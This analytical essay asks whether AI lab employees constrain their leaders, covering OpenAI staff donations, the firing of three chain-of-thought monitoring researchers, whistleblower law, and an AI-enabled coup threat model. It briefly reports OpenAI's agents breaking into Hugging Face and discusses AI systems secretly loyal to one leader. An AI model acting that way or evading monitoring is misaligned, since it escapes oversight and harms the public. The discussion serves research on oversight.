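The damage to OpenAI's reputation was a practical problem in Washington. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist there, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants, because OpenAI's executives fund it. Lehane's lobbyists might tell a senator that OpenAI supported a safety bill, but the senator would see its president's money going to candidates who opposed such bills. The problem got worse as OpenAI's official position moved toward regulation. By September, Lehane was calling for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). OpenAI was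 also preparing to go public. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, which campaigns for disclosure of corporate political spending, told Fearn that donations by top executives can be a serious risk to a company.

The recruitment argument was strong because Anthropic had taken the opposite side. In February it gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A safety researcher with offers from both companies could join one whose president was paying to defeat the author of the RAISE Act, or one that was funding the act's supporters. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that staff and outside critics have influence over labs partly because the labs fear that employees will decide they are "the bad guys", which makes talent harder to keep and hire. (He doesn't think Anthropic's own record is clean. Later in the year he criticised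 it for quietly circulating a draft federal bill that would have overridden most of the main state AI laws.)

### Donations to the other side

Some employees also gave to the campaigns that Brockman's fund opposed. Mission Local compiled these figures from federal filings up to June 2026.

| Donors | Recipient | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
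| Two OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that favours tighter safety rules | $205,000 |
| One OpenAI employee | Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores | $200,000 |
| 16 OpenAI employees | Bores's campaign | $86,000 |
| 17 OpenAI employees | Campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote a California AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed | $93,000 |

Together the employees gave about $584,000, so the Brockmans outspent them by more than 40 to 1. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $400,000 of the employees' total. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. In July, Guardrails Alliance said seven current employees had given it more than $215,000, but $200,000 of that came from Cerón Uribe.

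At most a few dozen people gave, out of several thousand employees. The count may include some who had left, since Transformer's list of OpenAI donors includes Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic by 2025. It may also miss staff who felt the same way, because donors' names are public and federal law bars foreign citizens without permanent residence from giving, which excludes colleagues on work visas. The donations show that some staff felt strongly, but not what the rest thought.

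The OpenAI employees' donations are still better evidence of conviction than a signature on a letter, because they gave their own money and, if their side won, tighter rules could slow OpenAI's releases and reduce the value of their equity. At Anthropic, by contrast, staff and leadership gave to the same side. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a committee that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards, and five of his employees gave it $2.2 million between them. Those employees' gifts are strong evidence of their beliefs but don't show whether they would oppose Amodei.

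OpenAI's defense of Brockman also gave its employees unusual protection. The company had said that all employees were free to donate and spoke only for themselves when they did, so punishing a researcher for giving to Guardrails Alliance would have undermined that defense.

### Whether staff changed Brockman's mind

According to Lovely's headline, employees "forced" Brockman to back down. The order of events supports the weaker claim that they influenced him. Staff confronted Lehane in May, the company distanced itself from the fund on 1 June, and about ten days later Brockman wrote to staff that he had no plans to give more. He cited the effect of his donations on the company and on them. He may have exaggerated their influence to please them, but he had little need to write to them unless their discontent worried him.

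The second payment was already late by the time of the May meeting. In February the fund had told the New York Times that the payment would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. Brockman also said in a May interview that he didn't agree with all of the fund's spending decisions, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Stan. A person familiar with the decision also said that Brockman had concerns. He may therefore have been hesitating before the confrontation with Lehane. That doesn't rule out staff influence, because Lehane's February memo suggests that employees were already asking about super PACs months before the confrontation.

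Outside pressure grew at the same time. Journalists exposed the influencer campaign in May, and Democrats in Congress were attacking the fund. When the news broke, Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said "the pressure is working" and credited progressives, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. Both have an interest in claiming a victory, but the outside critics probably did help, since much of what embarrassed staff came from their reporting.

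The employees' gifts to Guardrails Alliance probably had little to do with it. WIRED first reported them in mid-July, a month after Brockman's message.

Staff pressure best explains why Brockman put his decision in writing in June, and it probably helped turn a late payment into a cancelled one. It is too strong to say that staff forced him, because no one is known to have threatened to resign and employees could not stop him from spending his own money. Agreeing with them also saved him $25 million, so he would have needed less persuading than a leader asked to give up something valuable.

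### What did not change

Leading the Future kept the first $25 million. Losing the second $25 million mattered, since it would have increased the fund's receipts by about a third, but the fund still had plenty of money. In October it was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). It backed candidates including Andy Barr in Kentucky, who wants a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI.

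The fund softened some of its positions. It endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against the man who wrote it, and Build American AI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 after OpenAI did. Transformer notes that these shifts followed OpenAI's own, which is odd if the company had no influence over the fund. The endorsements also risked little, since New York had already enacted the RAISE Act and SB 315 had already passed.

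### How much the dispute tested staff

Brockman was president, a co-founder and one of Altman's closest allies. Some OpenAI employees opposed him openly, a few under their own names, and none is known to have suffered for it. This counts against the view that the company's staff will follow its leaders whatever they do.

The conditions for objecting were about as favourable as they could be, though. The donation was in public filings, so employees could object without revealing a secret. Somebody later passed Slack messages to reporters, but the objections didn't depend on that. Stopping the second payment would not have delayed a product or lowered the value of anyone's equity. The donors also had more freedom than most employees. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that they were hard to replace and had strong opinions, money to give and "presumably"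 job security.

Other leaders also had reasons to want the problem resolved, since Lehane's department had to keep explaining the fund to Congress and to colleagues. The board had no decision to make, so staff weren't choosing between it and the leadership. They weren't defending a formal rule either, because nothing in OpenAI's charter or policies prevented Brockman from giving money to whomever he liked, and he remained free to change his mind about the second $25 million.

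## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had been arguing about the design of its future models. Employees who objected to Brockman's donations, an issue further from the company's business, kept their jobs. OpenAI says the three researchers mishandled sensitive information, which they say was a pretext for firing them. Current employees have said almost nothing in public about the dismissals.

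### What the three worked on

Korbak and Balesni studied how to monitor a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning that many AI models now write out before they answer. A person or another AI system can read that text for signs of misbehaviour. A model that did more of its reasoning internally might be more capable, but its developers would see less of how it reached its answers. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, the two led a paper, co-authored by Wang, that urged companies to preserve this kind of monitoring.

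At OpenAI, Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and coined the term "pacing", which Pacing the Frontier adopted. Korbak and Balesni helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

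All three had voiced their worries openly. Zvi's newsletter, thezvi, quotes a post in which Balesni put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. In another post, Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

### The search for a leak

The dismissals followed a leak investigation described in a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times relayed in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that AI companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.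 He also says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt.

METR had meanwhile contracted Greenblatt to help read the records of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's own chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source. Its security team called in several employees and asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him.

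A week later, OpenAI called the three researchers into separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information.

### The two accounts

OpenAI gave its position in comments to reporters and in a public statement on 9 October, which Financial Express reprinted in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers gave theirs in interviews, posts on X and a joint letter.

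| Point | OpenAI | The researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason for the dismissals | Repeated violations of clear policies on sensitive information | A pretext; Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents |
| Contact with outsiders | Signal wasn't an approved channel, but using it wasn't the sole reason | Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and Balesni kept his managers informed |
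| The Astra leak | No public claim that the three were the source | They weren't the source and don't know who was |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself wasn't a problem | OpenAI told her this was why it fired her; she had asked the company to remove the access and had opened one sensitive email by mistake |
| Evidence | Employment matters are generally private | They received no written explanation of what they had mishandled |

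Outsiders can't check the most important parts of either account. OpenAI hasn't published its investigators' findings, and some of the Signal messages may no longer exist. The three researchers say that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", so even someone who had read every message might be unable to say whether any of them broke a rule.

OpenAI also says it found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined" in the researchers' letter. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the company told NPR the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. If that is true, the researchers either left out something significant they did or were never told what it was. Balesni invited the company to write to them with specific concerns and predicted that it wouldn't.

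Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, but a spokeswoman told the Journal that the access wasn't the issue. OpenAI may have objected to something Wang did with what she read, but it hasn't said so. Wang says she shared nothing and reported her mistake to the executive within minutes. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with her dismissal if her account is complete.

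All three were prominent advocates for safety, which looks bad for OpenAI, but an honest leak investigation could have led to the same people. Anyone who suspected Greenblatt would start with the staff who talked to him, and most of them were probably safety researchers who shared his worries. Comparing the three with the other employees whom investigators called in would be more revealing, but only OpenAI can do that. If some of those employees had broken the same rules, had never criticised the company and had kept their jobs, the researchers' explanation would be much more convincing.

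OpenAI also had good reasons to guard its designs. Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff "employee-like access" but still told its own employees not to share model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks. The Free Press Journal mentions that a man had recently been arrested on suspicion of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. OpenAI had also tolerated the three researchers' public criticism, at least until the leak.

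After the Journal's report, Balesni wrote that part of him wished the episode had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. This more innocent explanation seems at least as plausible as a planned purge. Both explanations could also be partly true, since managers tired of an employee's objections might be quicker to treat a borderline message as a betrayal.

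OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on the superalignment team, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Zvi suggests that OpenAI may have said so little about the October 2026 dismissals because it had told Aschenbrenner exactly what he did wrong, and he used the explanation to make the company look worse. Zvi accepts that there could also be legal and ethical reasons for keeping quiet.

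### A letter to the company's overseers

On 8 October the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They appealed to the company's formal oversight, addressing the letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to two advisory bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Under the exit terms that OpenAI dropped in 2024, a letter like this might have cost them their vested equity.

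They didn't ask for their jobs back. They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors and not use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. They also wanted OpenAI and other frontier companies to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor. They urged OpenAI to protect open discussion between its researchers and outside safety organisations, and to write clear rules for it "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

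OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. A research leader "strongly" endorsed them in a memo to staff on 7 October, the day before the letter became public. In the 9 October statement, the company's research leaders promised to announce contracts with outside assessors within weeks, accepted that monitoring needed an industry-wide commitment, and said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns.

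None of the three bodies appears to have answered in public, though they may have replied privately or asked to see the evidence. As far as outsiders can tell, the people who appealed to these overseers were answered instead by the managers whose decision they were questioning.

The board could have asked an independent reviewer to examine the investigators' file and publish a summary, as happened after Altman's dismissal. No comparable review has been made public for Korbak and his colleagues.

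### What their colleagues did

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were "afraid to talk to third parties now" and afraid to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has a grievance, but that fear would explain why those colleagues haven't said it themselves. Forlini describes continuing controversy inside the company in the week after the dismissals.

Zvi found that people still at OpenAI had not commented publicly. Former employees were less cautious. Girish Sastry wrote that OpenAI "throws around vague explanations" and expects people to forget. Pamela Mishkin told staff at every lab to think carefully about their work, because they could lose their jobs at any moment and their employer could break its commitments about how it used their research.

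The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which Wang urged employees to "take a stand now" and warned that OpenAI might otherwise push out others in the same way. No open letter from current staff has come to light, and nobody seems to have resigned in protest.

The researchers ended their letter with the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Hundreds of employees had posted those words in November 2023 while trying to get Altman back, and nearly the whole staff had signed a letter demanding his return.

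Both when OpenAI's chief executive was removed in 2023 and when the three researchers were dismissed in 2026, the people who made the decision alleged a breach of trust and gave no examples. The lack of examples outraged staff in 2023, but they did not publicly object to it in 2026. A weaker reaction to the loss of three researchers than to the loss of a chief executive was to be expected, and most of OpenAI's several thousand employees had probably never worked with the three.

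Uncertainty about the facts is therefore only part of the explanation. An employee who knew nothing about Altman's conduct or the Signal chats could have waited for evidence in both cases, but she signed the letter in the first and said nothing in the second. She may have had a good reason to treat the cases differently, since most companies refuse to discuss why they dismissed someone and many engineers would be angry with a colleague who leaked their work.

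Fear probably mattered more. Signing was the safe choice in 2023, but an employee who defended the three in October 2026 would have been among the first to do so, weeks after security staff had asked to look at people's phones. If she had ever messaged an outside researcher, she might not have wanted to draw attention to it.

Employees also had a financial reason to protest Altman's removal, but not the dismissal of the three safety researchers. Altman's removal put a share sale and the value of the whole company at risk. The researchers' dismissal threatened nobody else's equity, though a public revolt over it might have, because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. An employee with most of her savings in the company could also conclude that leaks about its best model were making her poorer.

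The protest had no leader either. In 2023 Altman's supporters included most of OpenAI's executives, and Microsoft offered everyone a job. Wang had been central to Pacing the Frontier, so firing her removed one of the few people known to have organised OpenAI's staff on safety. In Granovetter's terms, she had a low threshold. Others had left long before, and Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures of safety-minded people by May 2024. Four of them (Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo, Leike and Cullen O'Keefe) apparently hadn't signed the letter supporting Altman, so they had already shown they could hold out against nearly all their colleagues.

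Potential protesters also had little to demand, because OpenAI had accepted every recommendation in the letter and the researchers hadn't asked for reinstatement. Staff could still have demanded an independent review of the dismissals, but signing such a petition would have been awkward because it meant telling the leadership that they didn't believe its explanation.

Fear and the lack of an organiser probably mattered more than money, though these factors are hard to separate. The employees who had donated against Brockman's side earlier in the year were willing to risk some of their equity, but the company had also assured them that they were free to donate.

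### What outside assessors may hear from staff

On 12 September, before the dismissals, Altman had publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research (which Balesni had helped found), Transluce and Goodfire. The researchers' fear that OpenAI would drop METR hasn't come true. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors will see some unreleased models, training data and records from monitoring systems.

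The access is much narrower than an employee's. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* notes that these are short pilots, that the assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents but will instead look for misbehaviour in one large training run. Balesni wrote that in his last week he asked colleagues why auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more, and that nobody had a good answer.

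The limits on conversation matter most for employees. OpenAI has approved certain staff to talk to Apollo. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

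An engineer who thinks her manager is hiding a failed test can't discuss it with Apollo in confidence unless she is on the approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its arrangements over time. Some control is reasonable, because an assessor who could question anyone about anything might learn secrets unrelated to safety. But an employee who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs after contact with outsiders is unlikely to volunteer to speak to an assessor if the company will know.

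### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit from California

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman on 29 October about the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else who had raised concerns or talked to safety groups. They set a deadline of 13 November, but a letter from individual members of Congress can't compel an answer, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published one.

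The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face incident, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If so, OpenAI's leaders went ahead despite warnings from their own staff. OpenAI hadn't mentioned the warnings when it replied to an earlier letter from Casar in August.

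California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its testing of dangerous models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with his office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If Bonta is right about the subpoenas, he needs employees who are willing to tell him more than the company has.

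### Whom the law protects, and for telling whom

An employee who went to Bonta might have legal protection that she would lack if she went to METR. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they make certain disclosures. This group probably includes all three researchers but leaves out most of their colleagues. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's safety requirements, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

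SB 53 also limits who can receive the disclosure. The employee can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Outside evaluators aren't on the list, even if the company invited them in.

Suppose a safety engineer finds that someone has switched off the monitoring on a dangerous training run. If she reasonably believes this could lead to a catastrophe, SB 53 protects her when she tells her manager or Bonta's office, but not when she tells an Apollo assessor. The distinction is understandable, because a regulator has public duties and an evaluator is a private organisation. But the evaluator is more likely to understand what she is describing, and she may want an expert's opinion before she accuses her employer of endangering the public.

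Korbak's conversations with METR would therefore probably not qualify, but his warnings inside OpenAI might. He would have to persuade a court that he reported a specific and substantial danger, which could be hard if he warned about a general decline in monitoring. If he also showed that his warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway for legitimate reasons. It would have to produce the particulars it has so far kept private.

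The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill that Senator Grassley and colleagues introduced in May 2025, would protect many more people. It would cover employees and contractors throughout the industry, whether or not they worked on safety, and reports of security failures as well as dangers to the public. But it too would protect only reports to regulators, Congress and people inside the company who can act on them, so a researcher who took her doubts to an outside evaluator would still need her employer's permission.

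## Whether open disputes predict behaviour in a secret bid for power

The disputes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google became public, so staff could read about them, discuss them and decide what to do. A leader who meant to use a lab's AI to seize power would hide the plan from most of her staff. They might never discover it, and if they did, they might behave differently from the people who signed letters about Altman or the Pentagon.

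### Why people who seize power have needed helpers

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that the need for human cooperation has always limited people who want to seize power. Some soldiers and officials refuse when they think an order is illegal or wrong. Even willing helpers restrain a leader. Davidson told Filan in the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that a leader has to offer them a justification they can rally behind, which makes it hard to grab power brazenly.

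Advanced AI could remove this limit, the three researchers argue, if three things are true.

1. AI systems become better than the best human experts at the work that seizing power requires, including physical work.
2. Labs, armies and governments replace people with these systems, largely because of competition.
3. Some of the systems are loyal to one leader or a small group.

A leader in that position could get the work done without asking anybody who might say no. She could later replace even her supporters, so an employee who helped in the hope of a reward could not make her give it. The researchers also worry about AI with hidden loyalties and about powerful AI that only a few people can use, both of which would make it easier to act without staff noticing.

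The first premise assumes AI far more advanced than any that existed in April 2025, when Davidson and his colleagues were writing, though they noted that many researchers thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. The third premise is the most open to dispute. Davidson and his colleagues don't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because other people will want the systems to obey the law and ethical norms. But leaders have the authority and a motive to push for obedience to themselves. It is also hard to specify what an AI system should do when the law, its instructions and morality conflict, and in a crisis people may not look closely. In one of their examples, engineers at a lab want an AI worker to have ethical limits as well as legal ones, and managers overrule them because the extra limits would reduce productivity.

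The argument shows how a leader could stop depending on people. It doesn't show that any particular leader wants to.

### Five differences from an open dispute

| Point of comparison | Open disputes since 2023 | Secret bid for power | Staff as a check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What staff know | That there is a dispute, if not all the facts | Perhaps nothing until late | Weaker |
| Whether the act is plainly illegal | Usually not | Yes at the end, but perhaps not earlier | Stronger, though perhaps only late |
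| How many must help | Enough to keep the company running | As few as the leader can manage with | Weaker as the number falls |
| Time to react | Days to months | Perhaps hours once the bid is in the open | Weaker |
| Whether the lab can replace staff | Only with difficulty | Yes, if AI can do their work | Weaker as AI improves |

OpenAI's employees knew that the board had dismissed Altman, though not why. In a secret bid for power, staff might help without knowing that there was anything to refuse. Secrecy would also limit the leader, because she couldn't ask hundreds of employees to support her without telling them why. Predictions based on open disputes may therefore overestimate both the help and the resistance she would get.

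The staff who signed the letter for Altman were taking sides over a lawful decision, and there were respectable arguments for both. Someone who would sign a letter for a popular chief executive might well refuse to help him overthrow a government, if only for fear of prison. In this respect, the open disputes probably understate how much staff would resist. But *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that some of the actions that make a coup possible, such as giving an AI system a secret loyalty, aren't technically illegal, and that others look much like ordinary lobbying. If only the last step is plainly a crime, staff may have helped with all the others before they see a clear reason to stop.

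The number of helpers matters because any one of them can expose the plan. If each helper independently had a 5% chance of reporting it (all the figures here are invented), the chance that nobody talks would be about 0.6% with 100 helpers and 77% with five. If the leader picked five people she trusts, each with only a 1% chance of talking, it would be 95%. Real helpers influence one another, so the exact percentages mean little, but a leader clearly gains a lot from needing few people and choosing them herself. She can't do that in an open dispute, because the company stops working if most of its employees leave.

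### How often employees expose fraud

Corporate fraud offers better evidence than the lab disputes of what employees do when they discover a secret their bosses want to keep. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) started with 2,171 US shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. They excluded foreign companies, companies with less than $750 million in assets, and cases that looked frivolous, which left 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they searched the news coverage, about 800 articles on average, to find out who first exposed it.

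Somebody other than the company's own management or directors exposed the fraud in 152 cases. Employees exposed 17% of these frauds, more than any other group. Industry regulators and the media exposed 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Employees and industry regulators come across much of the evidence in their normal work, while the Securities and Exchange Commission has to look for it.

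Among the employees who spoke up and gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. About 40% of those who spoke up had hidden their identities (the manuscript gives both 37% and 45%). Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, had made any difference.

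Money did seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. A person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30% of the money recovered. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so healthcare workers are more likely than most to qualify. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% of those in other industries. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for regulation and for how hierarchical companies in each industry were. In a summary of the published study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) proposed extending such rewards to corporate fraud in general.

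The 17% is the employees' share of the frauds that somebody exposed, not the chance that an employee will report a fraud, since nobody knows how many stayed hidden. Employees came forward in only 27 cases, and most of the lawsuits were settled without any admission of wrongdoing. The researchers credited whoever brought each scandal to light, so for Enron they chose the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal over Sherron Watkins, the employee most people call its whistleblower. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter, they may have credited the reporter, which would make 17% too low.

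Employees would probably matter more in exposing a secret bid for power than in exposing a fraud. Fraud distorts a company's accounts, which auditors, analysts and investors study. None of them reads the records of what a lab's executives ask its AI to do, so an employee may be the only person who could notice a bid for power. An employee who reported it would probably get no reward and might lose a great deal of money.

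### What equity does to the decision to report

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) tested whether companies that misreport their finances give ordinary employees more stock options. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it gains value as the share price rises. The study covered 784 lawsuits against 663 companies from 1996 to 2011. It compared these companies with companies in an executive-pay database that had not been accused of misreporting, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016). The lawyer Cydney Posner (2016) gives the main results.

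| Companies | Options granted to ordinary employees, as a share of all the company's shares |
| --- | --- |
| Misreporting companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Misreporting companies, during it | 2.49% |
| Misreporting companies, after the public found out | 1.67% |
| Comparison group | 1.62% |
| Misreporting companies where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| Misreporting companies where no employee did | 2.44% |

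Companies granted employees more stock options while they were misreporting, and those that granted the most were less likely to have a whistleblower. The researchers argue that options pay employees to keep quiet, because the share price will fall if anyone exposes the misreporting.

They also admit that their evidence is "circumstantial", since they couldn't observe why any employee spoke or stayed silent. A published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, calls the evidence puzzling in several respects. Other explanations are possible. For example, a fast-growing company might hand out many options to attract staff, and its employees might be too new or too busy to notice anything wrong with the accounts.

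Equity might also have the opposite effect, because an employee who owns shares might want to stop a fraud before it destroys the company. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out this argument, but also cites Call and colleagues' finding that options appear to reduce whistleblowing. Dyck and colleagues grouped employees who held many options with the investors who are supposed to watch over a company, and found no evidence that people with money at risk were especially likely to expose fraud.

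In that test, a company counted as having high employee holdings if they averaged more than $6,699 per person. OpenAI's usual equity package in 2023 was worth $2 million over four years. Neither study shows how people behave with that much at stake, but if small holdings discourage whistleblowing, large ones seem unlikely to encourage it. An employee who exposed a plot by her own chief executive would presumably destroy much of the company's value, and most of her savings with it. Kokotajlo and Coxon were each prepared to give up equity when they left, so some people will speak out despite such a loss, but they were only two people among thousands.

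### Backing the side that looks like winning

If somebody exposes the plan, or the leader acts openly, staff will have to choose quickly, and each will want to know what the others will do. Soldiers face the same problem in a coup. Naunihal Singh studied it in *Seizing Power*, using 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and records of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed.

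Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains Singh's view that a coup is a coordination game, in which everyone has a reason to do what everyone else is doing. An officer who dislikes the plotters will still join them if he believes the rest of the army already has, because he doesn't want to be on the losing side or start a civil war. The plotters therefore succeed if they can make their victory look inevitable. This differs from the common view of a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins.

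Davidson told Filan that one-tenth of an army might win even if two-thirds would rather keep the old leader, as long as the two-thirds don't know that they agree with one another. As in Granovetter's threshold model, people may join a side other than the one they privately prefer.

Much of this fits OpenAI in November 2023, when each employee's best choice depended on what her colleagues would do. According to Sutton's (2016) review of the book, Singh also found that coups led by senior officers succeed more often and that past successes make people expect another. If the same is true of companies, a chief executive starts with an advantage over any employee who opposes him, and Altman's return in 2023 would make staff expect him to win again. But Arthur T. Demoulas, who won back his job at Market Basket in 2014, lost it in 2025.

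The comparison between lab employees and army officers is weaker because they face different dangers. Sutton points out that Singh's theory depends on officers caring more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their own beliefs. Lab employees don't expect violence from their colleagues. They can also leave the conflict by quickly moving to another lab, an option officers don't have, so they have much less need to be on the winning side.

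Sutton finds the statistical support for Singh's account thin, even for coups. That support consists of links between a coup's success and both the plotters' rank and the outcomes of past coups, and senior officers may succeed simply because they command more troops. Singh's account plausibly explains how lab staff might behave, but his data can't show that they would behave that way. The account would fit a lab better if the leader already had enough power to punish opponents outside the company, because changing jobs would then no longer keep them safe.

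Staff need to see one another's views, whichever side they would prefer. OpenAI's employees showed theirs by posting hearts on social media and adding their names to a list. A leader preparing a secret bid could restrict the company's internal channels beforehand, and Google has already closed many of the channels its staff used in 2018. If staff had only a few hours, the outcome might depend heavily on whether one or two well-known researchers publicly refused before everyone else concluded that the leader had won.

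### Whether AI is already replacing staff

Lab employees have been able to threaten their leaders because the labs couldn't easily do without their staff. The labs' figures for 2026 show AI taking over part of the staff's work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it added to its systems in May. In September it said Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so somebody else needs to check them.

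OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed a person to intervene. OpenAI hopes to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028.

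An engineer who used to write code and now decides what Claude should write, then checks the result, may be harder to replace than before, because more work depends on her. So these figures don't mean that Anthropic could do without 80% of its engineers. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led only about a quarter of the research. A mass resignation would badly hurt either company today. But Claude's share was almost nothing six months earlier, so this could change well before most employees' equity has vested.

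Partial automation can give each remaining employee more power while reducing the number of people a leader has to satisfy. For example, a lab that needs 1,000 researchers might automate nine-tenths of their work and keep 100 of them to do what AI can't. If all 100 refuse to work, research stops, just as it would have if all 1,000 had refused, so each of them is now ten times as important. But the leader has to persuade, pay or select only 100 people, and by the earlier arithmetic, a leak becomes less likely with every job she removes.

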